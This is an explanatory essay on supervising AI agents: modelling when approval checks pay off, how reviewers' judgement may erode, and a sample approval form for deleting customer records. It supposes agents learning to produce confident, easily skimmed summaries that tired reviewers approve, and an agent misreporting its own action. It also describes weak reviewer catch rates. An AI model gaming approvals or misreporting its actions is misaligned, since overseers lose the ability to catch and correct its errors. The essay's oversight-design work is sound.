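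### How often should an agent interrupt?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of approval as something that can be calculated. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo everything from that point.

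A check takes time, but finding an error late means inspecting and redoing more steps. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *T\**(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*F* + *R* + *T\**(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time for the check, *F* is the time to find and correct the error, and *R* is the time to redo the work. The sum covers every step *m* between *i* and *j*. *T\** is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the best place for each check.

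Suppose an agent adds eight items to a shopping cart. Each step takes 20 seconds to redo, a check takes 10 seconds, and looking at one step to find an error takes 5. We leave out the time spent explaining the correction because it does not affect where the checks should go. The table gives the expected time for checks and repairs, with the checks evenly spaced and the last one always at the end.

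| Planned checks | Each step 87.5% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 101 s | 26 s |
| 4 | 94 s | 44 s |
| 8 | 120 s | 83 s |

The less reliable agent completes all eight steps correctly only about 34% of the time, so checking after every second step is much better than waiting until the end. Checking after every step is slower than checking after every second one, because the extra checks take longer than the repairs they avoid. With the more reliable agent, a single check at the end is best.

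Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people and a simulated agent that edited images, filled shopping carts and played a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, checks placed by the model reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

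The agent made an error in six of each participant's seven trials, which favours frequent checking. The study also compared the model's checks only with a single check at the end, so evenly spaced checks might have saved people just as much time.

The model assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one. People in the first study failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials, and reviewers using the newer interface for web-browsing agents caught only 54% of wrong answers. The model also counts only time, although Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. With both changes, the value of a single check is roughly

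value = chance of an error × catch rate × loss avoided − cost of the check

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, reviewers catch half of those, and each check takes two minutes. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to repair, checking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.1 minutes per action, which is less than the time the check takes. If a mistake destroys records that take 40 hours to reconstruct, checking saves an average of 12 minutes per action, which easily justifies the two minutes spent. An agent reliable enough to work through a shopping list alone may therefore still need approval before it deletes records.

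### Does approving agents' work erode the skill to judge it?

The value of a check also depends on the catch rate, which may fall as people come to rely on agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails.

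An accountant who stops preparing accounts, for example, may gradually lose the ability to notice when a total looks too high. A newcomer who always uses an agent might never develop it. Both could still answer approval requests, and most of their answers would be right if the agent rarely made mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could make the agents worse. If a company treats approval as a sign of success and trains agents on it, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agents could then produce more of both, and reviewers would scrutinise the work even less. This is the robot-hand problem with an evaluator whose judgement declines over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

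The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence that people pay less attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation and generative AI, developers' accounts of tedious supervision, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That reduction doesn't show that the writers later became worse at judging essays. A better study would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without agents for several months, then test both groups on planted errors.

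One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often within a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their doubt is plausible, but neither side has long-term data on people who supervise agents.

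They propose six kinds of support. They draw most of the individual measures from earlier research, mark a few as new, and do not test any of them. Several experiments on agents bear on whether they would work:

| Support | Example | Evidence from work with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Analysts often adopted their agent's view, but the trial did not test this remedy |
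| Fewer and better-placed decisions | Reviewers check related actions together | Checks at intermediate points saved time in Zhou and colleagues' study |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The organisation plants known errors | Anthropic's planted commands measured a catch rate but did not test whether planting improves it |
| Training and practice | People regularly do the task without AI | Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, in a small sample |
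| Limits on workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate tasks | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but nobody tested breaks |
| Suitable roles | Reviewers have expertise and do not benefit from approval | Skill seems to help, but these studies did not test separate roles |

Planting errors has the strongest case as a measurement because it shows which errors reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and IMDA recommends tracking response times and refusals. Refusal rates are as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval figures, and a short response time may only mean the reviewer knows the task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

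Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits also has a drawback. The video editor wants her disk space back, so she has a reason to approve the deletion too quickly, but an independent reviewer such as the IT administrator would know less about the goal. An organisation that separates the roles has to tell the reviewer what the owner knows.

Friction may also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Written justifications and similar measures are probably best saved for decisions with serious consequences, because people who have to justify every routine action may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

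### A request to delete customer records

Suppose a furniture shop's sales manager asks an agent to delete old customer records, and the agent's approval request goes to the shop's database administrator. The deletion is serious enough to warrant a detailed request. The fields below come from the guidance and from information that reviewers lacked in earlier experiments. "Tested" means that an experiment included something similar, not that it proved a benefit.

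| Field | What the administrator sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Delete old customer records, but keep anything the accountants might need." Sales manager, 5 December 2026 | Tested, together with a full log |
| Exact action | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2019-12-05'` on the live database | Tested |
| Number of records | 4,218 of 61,300 customers. The database will also delete their 9,640 linked orders | Opinion |
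| Reversibility | Possible for 30 days from last night's backup, then permanent. Nobody has tested restoring individual customers | Opinion |
| Assumptions | "Old" means no order for seven years. The accountants do not need these orders | Tested, with mixed results |
| Unknowns | Whether any of these customers has an open warranty claim. The agent cannot access the warranty system | Opinion |
| Evidence | Links to the full list and to 37 selected customers who contacted support this year | Tested, with an uncertain benefit |
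| Alternatives | Move the records to an archive, exclude the 37 customers, or ask the accountants first | Opinion |

The test of four approval screens is the best evidence for the first two fields. Unsafe approvals fell when volunteers saw the exact action, and fell again when they saw the user's restriction with a full log. The administrator probably needs the instruction more than those volunteers did, because without it he would not know that the manager wanted to keep anything.

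The links to evidence follow one of the ledger's four design principles, though the ledger's advantage over the full log was uncertain. The administrator may not open the links, so the request includes the most worrying fact, the 37 recent contacts, in the field itself.

Lists of requirements and assumptions had mixed results with web-browsing agents, and people who missed an error were more confident when the list had green ticks. The request therefore presents the assumption about the accountants as a guess, without a green tick. If the administrator can't confirm it, he has a specific question to ask the accountants.

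The other four fields rest on opinion, though some of it is well informed. IMDA and AWS both use reversibility to decide which actions need approval, and most developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they looked more carefully at risky requests such as deletions. This doesn't show that putting the word "permanent" on a screen leads to better decisions. Users of web-browsing agents have asked to see what the agent failed to find, but the researchers did not test showing it to them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering alternatives so that reviewers aren't limited to accepting or rejecting one recommendation.

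The request leaves out the agent's recommendation and its argument for the deletion, although AWS advises showing the agent's reasoning. Yan's prompts also described actions without recommending approval. The administrator could ask for the agent's argument after recording a provisional decision.

The agent has to supply the assumptions, but the harness should fill in as much of the rest of the form as possible from the database, because the agent could misreport its own action. The harness can count the customers by running a search with the same date condition. Since the records may change before the administrator answers, it should count again immediately before deleting them, and ask again if the selection has changed.

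No experiment has tested the complete form. A company could test it by giving reviewers versions with one field missing, for both harmful and harmless deletions, and measuring how often they approve the harmful ones, how often they reject the harmless ones, and how long they take. Like the ledger, the form suits occasional decisions better than a stream of routine commands. For this deletion, the administrator could read the form in a few minutes and choose the archive instead, which clears the live database while he asks the accountants what they need.
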